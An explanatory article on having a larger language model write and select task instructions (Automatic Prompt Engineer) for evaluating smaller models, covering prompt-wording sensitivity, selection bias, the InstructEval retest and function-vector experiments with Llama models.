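# Using a stronger model to write the task instructions for evaluating smaller models

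## How a stronger model comes to write the test instructions

Researchers test a large language model by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it answers correctly. Before each question they usually put an *instruction*, a sentence or two that states the task, such as "Give the capital of the following country." A person can write the instruction, but since 2022 many researchers have had another language model write it, often one much larger than the models they want to test. That model produces dozens or hundreds of possible instructions, and the researchers try them on examples with known answers and use the best-performing one in the test. The practice usually follows Automatic Prompt Engineer, a method introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022).

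A score from such a test depends on both the model and the instruction. If a small model scores 55 and a large one 72, some of the difference may come from ability and some from wording that suits one model better than the other. How much comes from the wording depends on which model wrote the instruction, which model the researchers tried it on, and which examples they used.

### Why the test needs an instruction, and why its wording matters

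A language model continues text, and the word "Egypt" alone doesn't indicate whether the tester wants the capital, the currency or the continent. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, use this example to show two ways to specify the task. The tester can put solved examples, called *demonstrations*, before the question (Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago, France with Paris) and let the model infer the pattern, or can give an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city." The *prompt* is everything the model receives: the instruction, any demonstrations, and the question. A *few-shot* test includes a few demonstrations. A *zero-shot* test has none, so the model usually depends on the instruction to identify the task.

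The same task can be described with many different instructions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses six to ask for antonyms, including "Give me the antonym of the following word" and "Task Definition: Given a word, provide its antithesis." A human reader would treat these as the same request, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, differed by as much as a factor of four on the same set of words, depending on which instruction or demonstration prompt was used.

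In a tighter measurement from October 2026, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues gave models 100 short tasks and required each reply to have exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words, and within each comparison only the sentence stating the limit changed. Across eleven models, replies had the correct number of words 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

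The models' ranking also changed. With the wording "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved into first, and 24.1% of the model pairs with a clear order switched places.

The controls suggest that clumsy English doesn't fully explain this, so advising testers to write plainly may not help much. Five human annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" demands exactly N words, yet the models complied 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain version. An ordinary positive sentence, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", lowered compliance by 18.2 percentage points in a panel of nine models. When Zhan and colleagues instead required a reply in the data format JSON, the "avoid" wording did best of the three they tried, at 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive one.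 Testers therefore have to run the different wordings to find out which works.

The effect appears widely, not only in counting words, which is a narrow and perhaps unusually brittle skill. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence, including an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the scores and the ranking. In that evidence, even Llama-2-70B-chat, the largest model of its family, scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

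In *Same Question, Different Answers*, however, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models and found that overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, although individual answers flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates that reached more than 23%. When every question gets its own paraphrase, gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. A single instruction applies to every question, so there is less reason to expect its effects to cancel out. Some still may, because Sadrieh found in experiments on four models that a single phrasing is rarely the best or the worst for every example.

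### The procedure

The procedure varies between studies, but it usually starts with a data set of input–output pairs, such as countries and their capitals, reviews and their ratings, or questions and their answers. The *proposer* is the model that writes the instructions, and the *target model* is the one whose performance the researchers want to measure.

1. Divide the pairs. One part, usually from the portion of the data set meant for training, serves for writing and choosing instructions. The rest becomes the *test set*, and nobody touches it until the end.
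2. Show the proposer a handful of pairs and ask what instruction would lead someone from the inputs to the outputs. Zhou and colleagues used five pairs for each task.
3. Ask for several *candidates*, that is, possible instructions, and repeat the request. Davidson and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B write ten at a time, twenty times over, which gives up to 200 for one task.
4. Remove duplicates.
5. Score each candidate on the *selection set*, the labelled examples kept for this purpose. The researchers put the candidate in front of every question, run a model, and count the correct answers.
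6. Keep the candidate with the highest score, or the top few.
7. Run the chosen instruction on the test set and report that score.

Steps 5 and 6 are a small optimization problem. Let M(ρ, q) be the answer that model M gives to question q under instruction ρ. The score of ρ is the share of the n pairs (q, a) in the selection set for which M(ρ, q) = a, and the researchers choose the ρ with the highest score. M may be the proposer itself, one of the target models, or each target model in turn, and this decision is important because it can change which instruction is chosen.

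The proposer in step 2 is given only the pairs, which can fit more than one task. Yang and colleagues describe a set of demonstrations meant to link products to their makers. One of them linked the Hwasong-6, a missile, to North Korea, which is both its maker and its country. When the model was then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, it answered "America" instead of "Dodge". A proposer can presumably make the same mistake and write a clear instruction for the wrong task. Step 5 will usually remove such a candidate because it leads to few correct answers, unless the two tasks have the same answers on most of the selection set.

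Step 7 needs fresh examples because choosing the highest-scoring candidate tends to inflate its score. Even if all the candidates are equally good, their scores on a finite set of examples will differ by luck, and the top scorer will tend to be one that had good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) points out that this happens even though the model's parameters stay fixed, because the bias comes entirely from comparing candidates on the same examples used for the reported score. The *inflation* of an instruction is its score on the selection set minus its accuracy on held-out examples. It can be large or negligible, depending on the number of candidates and the number of examples used to score them.

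Their guide is for social scientists who use language models to label texts, but its division of the data also applies directly here. They advise putting 10–20% of the labelled examples into an exploration set, where the researcher may read the errors and rewrite prompts freely. The researcher then stops changing the candidate prompts, uses a selection set of 40–60% to choose between them, and computes the final score on the remaining 20–30%. Rewriting a candidate after seeing the selection results would bring the bias back.

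A clean test set corrects only the accuracy estimate for this instruction on this model. It does not show how the model would have done with another wording, or whether the instruction suits the other models in the comparison.

### Why researchers hand over the writing

Zhou and colleagues have a model write the instructions to save human labour. People have little idea in advance which wording will suit a given model, so they have to test different wordings on it. With 50 data sets, roughly the number Davidson and colleagues used in their experiments, 200 candidate instructions each would come to 10,000, more than a person would want to write by hand.

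Some studies also need varied wording because they test its effect. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores move when the wording of the problems changes. Mistral-Large, a model bigger than any of the eight being tested, rewrote 1,500 benchmark problems, and the study ended up with about 20 usable versions of each. A second model checked that every version still had the original answer. That check is easier for a rewritten problem than for an instruction inferred from examples, which may have no original wording to compare with.

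The third reason is that many data sets come without instructions. To use a list of countries and capitals made for research on demonstrations as a zero-shot test, for example, someone has to write an instruction. Having a strong model write it keeps the researcher from favouring a personal style, but introduces the model's style instead. Fang and colleagues recommend using chatbots to generate prompt templates, provided the researcher reviews every template against the aims of the study.

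### Four ways to use the candidates

Once the candidates exist, a researcher who wants to compare a small model with a large one can use them in four ways.

- *A static prompt.* Every model gets the same prompt, unchanged. A person may have written it, or a proposer may have, with no search for the wording that suits any particular model.
- *Selection on the strong model.* The researcher scores the candidates on the strongest model, often the proposer itself, and gives the winner to everyone. For the other models this is *transfer*: the use of an instruction that the researcher selected on a different model.
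- *Selection on each target model*, or *per-model tuning*. Every model gets the candidate on which it scored best, so the models may face different wordings.
- *An average over many instructions.* Every model runs on the whole set, and the researcher reports the mean, ideally with the spread.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are three instructions and the following scores are exact percentages with no sampling error.

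| Invented scores | Small model | Large model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction A | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Instruction B | 55 | 72 | 17 |
| Instruction C | 62 | 71 | 9 |
| Average of the three | 52.3 | 71 | 18.7 |
| Each model's best | 62 | 72 | 10 |

A researcher who uses prompt A for both models reports a gap of 30 points. Choosing the prompt that works best on the large model leads to B and a gap of 17. Averaging across the prompts gives a gap of about 19. If the prompt is tuned for each model, the small model gets C, the large one gets B, and the gap shrinks to 10. All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

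The gap of 30 is the difference between the models under sentence A, which matters if people will really use sentence A. The gap of 17 is relevant to a company that has tuned its prompt on an expensive model and wonders what it would lose by switching to a cheap one without rewriting anything. The gap of 19 is what a user would see on average by picking one of these wordings at random. The gap of 10 is the best of the four for a claim about what the models are *able* to do, because a model that reaches 62 under C clearly did not score 40 under A for lack of skill. But the gap of 10 depends on which instructions were tried, and a fourth might raise the small model to 68 or the large one to 80.

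Selection on the strong model is more fragile than it looks because the large model's scores hardly differ. On a selection set of 100 examples, the standard error of a score near 71% is about 4.5 points, so A, B and C could easily rank in any order. The choice among them makes almost no difference to the large model's score but changes the small model's by up to 22 points, so a few lucky answers could determine whether the published gap is 30, 17 or 9 points.

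Real models may not behave like the invented pair, in which the small model is sensitive to the prompt and the large one is steady. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) ran ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters under several kinds of prompt and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the gap was 8 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is nearly twice the size. Across their five benchmarks, the correlation between size and sensitivity ran from −0.24 to 0.47, which is too weak and inconsistent to predict a model's sensitivity from its size. However, the range of sizes is narrow, so we can infer little about how an 8-billion-parameter model compares with one fifty times larger.

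Thakur and colleagues found that rewording the problems gained weak models more correct answers than it lost them, while strong models lost more than they gained. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mistral-7B failed the original wording but solved at least one rewording for 37.6% of the problems, and the reverse happened for only 9%. Much of the difference between weak and strong models arises because a model that already answers 93% correctly can gain at most 7 points. The difference still matters to anyone searching for good wordings, because the weaker model has more room to benefit.

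A researcher also can't count on the strong model to choose instructions that work well for other models. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, collects evidence that prompts optimized for one model are suboptimal for another, and that the best templates fail to transfer even between members of one family. In one of the cited studies, different models' rankings of the same prompts had a Kendall's W of only 0.238, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

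### Three risks

The procedure can go wrong in three ways. Scores may be inflated if researchers report the winning instruction's accuracy on the same examples they used to select it. The wording may suit some models better than others, which would account for part of the gap between their scores. The scores may also no longer measure the ability that the researchers say they measure.

The last of these concerns *construct validity*, or how well a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychology, where testers needed a way to assess tests of things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Mathematical skill in a language model is a construct in the same sense. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives a way to check construct validity using two mathematics benchmarks,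 MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. If MATH scores correlate no more strongly with FrontierMath scores than with scores on geography trivia, it is hard to argue that either test measures anything specifically mathematical.

An instruction can stop a score from reflecting whether a model's answers are correct, and this can go unnoticed. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave five models multiple-choice science questions and scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was about 80% under ordinary prompts but 14% under a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. The models had mostly reached the right answers, but their replies began with words like "Let" or "Looking" instead of the answer letter. When the researchers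 had each model add a final answer letter to its existing reasoning, accuracy returned to 81%.

A search over candidate instructions would make this kind of fault harder to see. Under that scorer, an instruction to reply with a single letter would beat an instruction to think first by more than 60 points, and the researchers would keep it as the better way to ask science questions.

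## Automatic Prompt Engineer and its retest on thirteen smaller models

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) grew out of an experiment in which a model wrote instructions without a search for the best one. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model can describe a task in addition to carrying it out. They collected 24 small tasks, such as giving the first letter of a word, making a noun plural, putting a sentence into the passive, finding an antonym and rating how similar two sentences are. For each task, they showed the model five input–output pairs, presented in a short story about a friend who received an instruction and wrote the outputs. The story ended with "The instruction was" for the model to complete.

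They then gave each instruction to a model without the five pairs and measured its *execution accuracy*, the share of 100 fresh examples for which the model produced the right output. The best model at writing instructions was the largest InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its instructions averaged 43.6%, against 66.4% for those of human annotators who saw the same kind of five-pair puzzle. The original GPT-3, equally large but without the fine-tuning, averaged 6.5%, and six smaller models all scored below 9%.

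InstructGPT executed every instruction in this comparison, including its own, and Honovich and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results in its favour. Some instructions also worked for the wrong reasons. For plurals, a common one was "Add 's' to the end of each word", but the executing model still turned "life" into "lives". For the passive, 98% of InstructGPT's instructions were to swap the subject and the object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3's most common attempt was "The friend wrote the following output:", which isn't an instruction. GPT-3's texts still scored higher on this task than InstructGPT's, because that line often led the executing model to rephrase the input in the passive. For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input", and the executing model reversed the letters.

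Execution accuracy measures how a text affects one particular model, so a high score doesn't establish that the text describes the task. APE searches for texts that score high on this measure.

### How APE works

Zhou and colleagues treat an instruction as a small program in English and the model as the computer that runs it. They look for the instruction ρ* with the highest expected score:

ρ* = argmax over ρ of E[ f(ρ, Q, A) ]

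This is the optimization from the general procedure, except that the expectation runs over all the questions Q and answers A that the task could contain, and f can be any score for a single answer. APE estimates the expectation on a set of training examples. Once the proposer has written the candidates, APE scores and selects them in a loop:

1. Draw a random subset of the training examples.
2. Score every candidate on that subset with the target model.
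3. Keep only the top k per cent of the candidates.
4. Put the survivors into the next round as they are, or have a model write variations on them and put those in.

The loop ends when the set of candidates settles, and APE returns the one with the highest score on the full training set.

The proposer can write the candidates in two ways. *Forward generation* uses the story from Honovich and colleagues, with the pairs first and the instruction at the end. It works with any model that continues text, but the instruction has to come last, and instructions usually come first in ordinary writing. *Reverse generation* leaves a gap for the instruction near the beginning, after a phrase such as "I instructed my friend to", and uses a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

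The search can score a candidate instruction by its execution accuracy or by the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, log P(A | ρ, Q). In principle, log probability can distinguish between candidates even when all of them are poor. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 2% under one instruction and 30% under another, both instructions may have an accuracy of 0, but their log probabilities differ. Zhou and colleagues compared the two scores on 250 instructions for each of the 24 tasks. Execution accuracy correlated better with accuracy on test examples, so they made it the default.

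Scoring every candidate on every training example takes a lot of computation, so Automatic Prompt Engineer filters them in stages. All candidates start on a small subset. Those that score above a threshold get a new, non-overlapping subset, and the algorithm updates their running average. Only the last few candidates are scored on the whole training set. However, a good instruction can drop out early through bad luck on a handful of questions.

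The variations in step 4 made little difference. New rounds improved the typical candidate, with gains levelling off after about three rounds, but the best candidate tended to stay the same. APE therefore writes and filters only one batch of candidates by default.

### The results of 2022

In the main experiments, InstructGPT wrote the candidate instructions and also followed them, both during selection and in the final test. Zhou and colleagues report that the chosen instructions matched or beat human ones on all 24 induction tasks. The interquartile mean, the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human instructions. APE also beat the method of Honovich and colleagues on every task. That method has no selection step.

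An earlier version of APE reached human level on only 19 of the 24 tasks. Zhou and colleagues reported "24 of 24" after changing settings, such as the number of candidates per set of demonstrations, and rerunning the other five. Accuracy at picking the animals out of a list rose from 12.6% to 61.2%, and accuracy on the passive-voice task rose from 62.2% to 100%. The "24 of 24" counts three of the rerun tasks as human-level even though their new means were still below the human ones, by a point or less.

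At least one of the 24 successes resulted from a scoring flaw. On Rhymes, where the model must give a word that rhymes with the input, the winning instruction was to write a function that "outputs the string with the first letter capitalized". InstructGPT returned the same word with a capital letter and scored 100%, because the scorer accepted every word as a rhyme for itself. An instruction to write a rhyming word scored 55%. Four of the five instructions that survived filtering worked by getting the model to repeat the input. When Zhou and colleagues added demonstrations with real rhymes, accuracy under the capital-letter instruction fell to 3%.

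*BayesPO* (2026) reran APE on the same 24 tasks, and the results show that the selection step does little to filter out untidy text. The best APE instruction for antonyms was to transform the word into its opposite, followed by "However, I'm glad that there's no instruction to do that". It reached 75% on the test.

The comparison with human-written instructions is also uneven. The APE instruction was the best of dozens on the training examples. The human instructions had passed a manual check for correctness, which removes wrong descriptions but doesn't find the wording that suits InstructGPT best. In one experiment, the human phrase had also been chosen by testing. Earlier researchers had tried at least nine phrases to make a model reason before answering, and "Let's think step by step" had scored highest, with 78.7% on the arithmetic problems of MultiArith. APE's phrase, which starts "Let's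 work this out in a step by step way", scored 82.0%. It also raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%, and it helped on six of a wider set of 12 tasks. A lead of two or three points over a selected human phrase seems a fairer guide to what the search adds than a lead over unselected instructions, although the tasks were different.

Zhou and colleagues also tested APE on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark. APE beat the default human prompt on 13 tasks, tied on four and did worse on four. On the scoring scale, 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expert performance. The largest gain was in counting objects, from 2 to 44. The losses included spotting logical fallacies, where the score fell from 24 to 12, and a task about humorous edits to film and band names, where it fell from 1.3 to −14.7.

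On six tasks, test accuracy kept rising as Zhou and colleagues increased the number of candidate instructions from 4 to 128, with smaller gains towards the end. It reached human level at 64 candidates. They chose 50 as the default.

Eight OpenAI models also served as proposers, writing 250 instructions each. Larger models and instruction-tuned models wrote better instructions on average. All of InstructGPT's instructions for forming plurals worked reasonably well. On a harder task, listing the words in a sentence that start with a given letter, even InstructGPT wrote off-topic instructions about half the time. But the small models also wrote some good instructions, and with enough candidates the selection step found them. APE beat the no-selection method with all eight proposers.

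A weak proposer can therefore be good enough if the researcher scores more candidates, but at September 2022 prices the largest model was the cheapest proposer overall. The small models tended to keep writing up to the 50-token limit, and most of the cost came from running InstructGPT on these long instructions during scoring. Search takes many model calls whichever proposer is used. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts methods such as APE at 100 to 1,000 calls for each new task.

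### Truthful answers that say nothing

TruthfulQA uses 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and fiction, to test whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Each answer is scored separately for truth and informativeness. "No comment" counts as true because it asserts nothing false, but it is hardly informative. Zhou and colleagues scored the answers with two models that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned for the purpose. Those models had agreed with human judgments more than 90% of the time.

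Zhou and colleagues drew 100 questions at random for selecting instructions and kept the other 717 for the test. InstructGPT wrote 200 candidate instructions by reverse generation. Each time, the prompt contained six question–answer pairs, and the model filled in the instructions that a Professor Smith had received before giving those answers. The researchers then selected for truth, for informativeness and for both together, each time keeping the ten instructions that scored best on the 100 questions. Averaging the published test scores of each set of ten gives the following.

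| Selected for | True | Informative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 91% | 29% | 20% |
| Informativeness | 65% | 76% | 41% |
| Both at once | 68% | 74% | 41% |

For comparison, the original benchmark's human-written "help" prompt produced answers that were both true and informative about 30% of the time. Prompts selected for both qualities scored clearly higher. Zhou and colleagues put little weight on this comparison, because nobody had chosen the "help" prompt with care.

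The first row matters more for anyone who uses an instruction found by search in a test. InstructGPT gets very high truth scores with those ten instructions, and most of them achieve this by letting the model refuse to answer. One forbids questions about religion, politics or personal opinion (95% true, 22% informative). Another lets the model decline by saying it has no comment (92% true, 28% informative). A researcher who reported only the truth score would announce a large improvement, even though the share of useful answers had fallen to about two thirds of what the ordinary human prompt gave.

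The separate test set could show whether an instruction had won by luck, but not whether it had won by exploiting the scoring rule. Zhou and colleagues found that the top ten instructions on the 100 selection questions also did well on the other 717, which is to be expected because "No comment" is as true of a new question as of an old one.

Zhou and colleagues also warn against comparing these numbers with other people's TruthfulQA scores. The benchmark is meant for models that have seen none of its questions, and APE had used 100 of them. They call their results "not in any way compatible with the original benchmarks" and say their setup was not *true few-shot learning*, in which the tester has no labelled examples beyond the few demonstrations to use in choosing a prompt.

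### The retest

A year later, *InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested seven ways of choosing an instruction on thirteen open models from the BLOOM, GPT Neo, LLaMA and OPT families. The models ranged from 1.1 billion to 20 billion parameters. All were *base models*, which are trained to predict the next word, with no further training in following instructions. Five of the nine tasks were classification, two used multiple-choice questions, and two used open factual questions.

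Two of the seven methods require no knowledge of the task. One omits the instruction, and the other uses a generic line such as "Solve the following task:". Two more represent human-written instructions. PromptSource is a public collection of prompts that people wrote and curated for more than 170 data sets. The "ad hoc" method represents instructions that a practitioner writes quickly, although ChatGPT wrote them by paraphrasing the ones in PromptSource. The remaining three, "Low Perplexity", RLPrompt and APE, are automatic. "Low Perplexity" takes a pool of ChatGPT paraphrases and picks the one that the target model predicts best. RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning and can produce strings such as "undergradCam firmwareCam".

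A large model and a small one may score very differently on the same task, so Ajith and colleagues did not average the raw accuracies. They used a measure called *mean relative gain*. Let s be the accuracy of model m on task t with a given method, and μ the average accuracy of that model on that task across all the methods. The relative gain is

100 × (s − μ) / μ

and the mean relative gain is the average of this over the thirteen models. If a model averages 40% on a task and reaches 44% with one method, that method has a relative gain of 10 for that model.

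With no demonstrations in the prompt, the curated human instructions did best on six of the nine tasks and leaving out the instruction did best on the other three, so none of the three automatic methods came first on any task. The table gives the zero-shot gains for four of the seven methods.

| Task | No instruction | Curated human | ChatGPT paraphrase | APE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 2.3 | 5.8 | −0.3 | −15.6 |
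| ANLI (does one text follow from another?) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −3.9 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 2.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | −3.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Emotion (tweets) | −5.3 | 5.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| HellaSwag (choose the ending) | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 5.9 | −3.4 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA (open questions) | −3.1 | 17.0 | −2.0 | −4.7 |
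| NQ-Open (open questions) | −25.7 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

In the retest, APE was below average on seven tasks, average on one and above average on one. This is much weaker than the original result, in which APE matched people on all 24 tasks.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret than the ranking. The gains for a task must add up to zero across the methods, so APE's very poor result on AG News raises the other six methods' gains by 2.6 on average. The gains are also percentages of a model's average accuracy, not points of accuracy. Small models may answer few open questions correctly, and for a model that averages 5%, one extra correct answer in a hundred is a gain of 20. The gains of 17 and 22 for the human instructions may therefore correspond to only a few points of accuracy. Without AG News and the two sets of open questions, the curated instructions average a gain of about 0.9 and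 APE about −1.3, a difference that could easily be too small to notice in practice. The table of gains in InstructEval has no error bars, though each figure averages over five instructions per method.

APE's results also varied by model. On open questions, it was below average for the seven models under 6 billion parameters (−4.9) and above average for the six larger ones (+5.3). For the two LLaMA models, it was the best method on these questions, at 12.6 compared with 7.8 for the curated human instructions. On classification, it did badly in both size groups, and worse for the larger models.

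When Ajith and colleagues put six demonstrations in the prompt, the choice of instruction mattered much less, and omitting the instruction worked best on four of nine tasks. APE was still 15.4 below average on AG News, even though the demonstrations showed the model which labels to use.

### Why the two results disagree

Ajith and colleagues used "OpenAI DaVinci", which was not one of the thirteen models under test, to write and score the candidate APE instructions. They then gave the highest-scoring ones to the thirteen models. This is selection on the strong model followed by transfer, whereas Zhou and colleagues had both selected and tested instructions on InstructGPT.

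"DaVinci" could mean the original GPT-3 or an InstructGPT model such as text-davinci-002, but InstructGPT is more likely. Ajith and colleagues ran the official APE code, and the guide to that code, *automatic prompt engineer*, gives text-davinci-002 as the default proposer. The one APE instruction they print is also a fluent description of the task, which the original GPT-3 seldom produced in the experiments of Honovich and colleagues. Either way, the models tested were roughly 9 to 160 times smaller than the one used for the search.

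An appendix to the APE paper suggests that this arrangement would work badly. Zhou and colleagues took instructions selected on InstructGPT and tried them on the original GPT-3, using six of the tasks. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped less with human-written instructions. InstructEval found the same ordering a year later, but the two models in the APE test were the same size, so a difference in size isn't needed to produce it. When GPT-3 wrote and selected its own instructions, they worked much better on GPT-3 than either the human ones or InstructGPT's. However, some of them contained solved examples, which made them closer to few-shot prompts than to instructions. The one selected for the passive task was little more than a string of examples.

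Changing the proposer lowered performance much less than changing the target model. When two other large models, OPT-175B and Codex, wrote the candidate instructions and InstructGPT still selected among them, the results nearly matched those from InstructGPT's own candidates. Which model writes the instructions seems to matter less than whether they are selected using the model that will be tested.

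The lack of instruction tuning probably contributes, but it can't explain the conflict by itself. A base model that ignores instructions should ignore human-written ones too, but the curated instructions helped on most tasks. Base models may respond better to text that resembles what would naturally come before an answer. The PromptSource example for AG News is a question, "What label best describes this news article?", while the APE example is an order to classify each input. This explanation is a guess from one pair of examples, and Ajith and colleagues did not test it.

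The tasks differ too. Five example pairs are enough to show that a task is about plurals, but they may not show every category in a set of news stories. The APE instruction for AG News lists the four real labels, World, Business, Sci/Tech and Sports, and adds "U.S.", which isn't one. A capable model might still classify most stories correctly, in which case the scoring step wouldn't catch the mistake. A weaker model may use the extra label. But both studies include judging whether a film review is positive or negative. In the induction set, APE matched or beat the human instructions on this task, and its best instruction reached 94% accuracy. On IMDB, APE scored below average and the curated instructions scored well above average. The IMDB reviews are longer, but the difference in tasks doesn't explain much of this change in results.

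ChatGPT's paraphrases did better than APE's instructions on seven of the nine tasks, and a model wrote both, so machine authorship doesn't explain the result either. The difference is that ChatGPT started from a correct human description, while APE's proposer had to work out the task from examples.

That leaves noise in selecting the best instruction. In its simplified mode, the APE code generates 50 candidates by default and scores them over 20 rounds, each of which tests a third of the candidates on five examples apiece. Each candidate is tested on about 32 examples on average, though promising ones get more. A score near 70% on 32 examples has a standard error of about 8 points. If Ajith and colleagues used similar settings, some of their winners were probably mediocre instructions that scored well by chance.

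Noise and transfer would have a similar effect, because both weaken the link between an instruction's score during selection and its performance in the test. As that link weakens, the chosen instruction becomes more like a random candidate. On the induction tasks, a random InstructGPT candidate scored 43.6%, against 66.4% for a human instruction. APE matched human instructions only through selection, so weaker selection could lower its results a lot. Selecting instructions separately on each of the thirteen models would distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove the transfer but leave the noise. Ajith and colleagues did not do this for APE. On a poster for *InstructEval*, they conclude that prompts which work well for one model or task may not transfer, and that a search for each setting "may be unavoidable".

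### Later evidence

Ajith and colleagues kept the same conclusion in the version of the study they published in June 2024. Later work has mostly narrowed that conclusion rather than overturned it.

The most useful comparison is *Auto-Instruct* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested an instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-003, on 118 tasks. The model received a short human description of each task and rewrote it in several styles, such as one sentence, one paragraph or a list of steps. Including the human originals, there were 22 candidate instructions per task. In the zero-shot test on 91 tasks, the human instructions scored 46.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and a randomly chosen candidate scored 45.8. On the other 27, harder tasks, accuracy was 45.6% with the human instructions and 46.0% with a random candidate. So when the same tuned model writes and follows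 the instructions, and starts from a description of the task, the disadvantage of model-written instructions nearly disappears before any selection.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a separate, smaller model on 575 other tasks to predict which candidate would suit each question. Selecting candidates this way raised the two scores slightly, to 49.5% and 47.4%. This supports the view that APE did poorly in InstructEval because it had to guess the task and because its instructions were moved between models. The evidence is indirect, since text-davinci-003 is neither small nor a base model.

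Studies of newer optimizers report mixed results. On an ontology-building task, *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) found that automatic optimization raised the F1 score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.44 but that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode by only 0.02. *AutoPDL* (2025), which searches over prompting patterns and demonstrations but does not change the instruction's wording, found nothing better than the plain zero-shot prompt on GSM8K for three Granite models of 8 to 34 billion parameters. According to the summary of recent literature in *p1* (2026), prompts optimized for one model can sometimes work on related models but can also overfit to narrow patterns.

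A repeat of InstructEval using small instruction-tuned models, with instructions selected on each model, would settle the matter. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that direct tests of automatic optimization against simple prompting under identical conditions "remain limited". The 2023 ranking therefore stands for base models of up to 20 billion parameters that are given instructions found by a search on another model. It is weak evidence about today's small models, most of which are instruction-tuned.

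## Llama 405B writing instructions for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters

Davidson and colleagues selected instructions separately for each of twelve small models, which InstructEval had not done for its thirteen. Five of the twelve were base models, and seven were *post-trained*, meaning further trained to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. The study shows how well small models perform with instructions from a much larger one, but not whether a person would have written better instructions, because it has no human-written ones to compare. Its appendices give enough detail to trace most of the choices behind the results.

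Davidson and colleagues at Meta and New York University wanted to know whether a model forms the same internal representation of a task from demonstrations as it does from an instruction. They weren't trying to rank models. They presented the work at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference.

### Function vectors

They looked for the representation with a method from Todd, Li and colleagues' *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). It works on *attention heads*, small components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The method has four steps.

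1. For each task, collect 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, and compute the average output of every head at the end of those prompts.
2. Take 25 prompts that give no usable information about the task, such as demonstrations with the answers shuffled. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. This rise is the head's *causal indirect effect*.
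3. Average the effects over tasks and keep the 20 heads with the highest scores.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of those 20 heads. The sum is the *function vector*.

In symbols, the effect of head *a* on an uninformative prompt p̃ is

P(correct answer | p̃, with *a* set to its task average) − P(correct answer | p̃).

To test the vector, the researchers give the model a bare input, such as "Egypt", and add the vector to its internal state about a third of the way through the layers. If the model answers "Cairo", the vector has supplied the missing information about the task.

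To do this with instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced them with uninformative texts. These were random strings of tokens (the chunks into which a model divides text), snippets of Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks, all roughly matched for length and for the probability the model assigned them. The replacements for "Create an opposing term" included "The adult cattle egret" and "Provide the plural version".

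Function vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare questions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The 20 heads that mattered most for instructions were mostly different from the 20 that mattered most for demonstrations. The two lists shared seven heads in each of the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in each of the 8-billion-parameter ones.

### How the large model wrote the instructions

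The 50 tasks come from Todd and colleagues' public collection. They include translating a word, naming an antonym, capitalizing a letter and picking the animal out of a list of objects. Another task uses countries and capitals that Todd and colleagues got from ChatGPT, so language models wrote its questions, answers and instructions.

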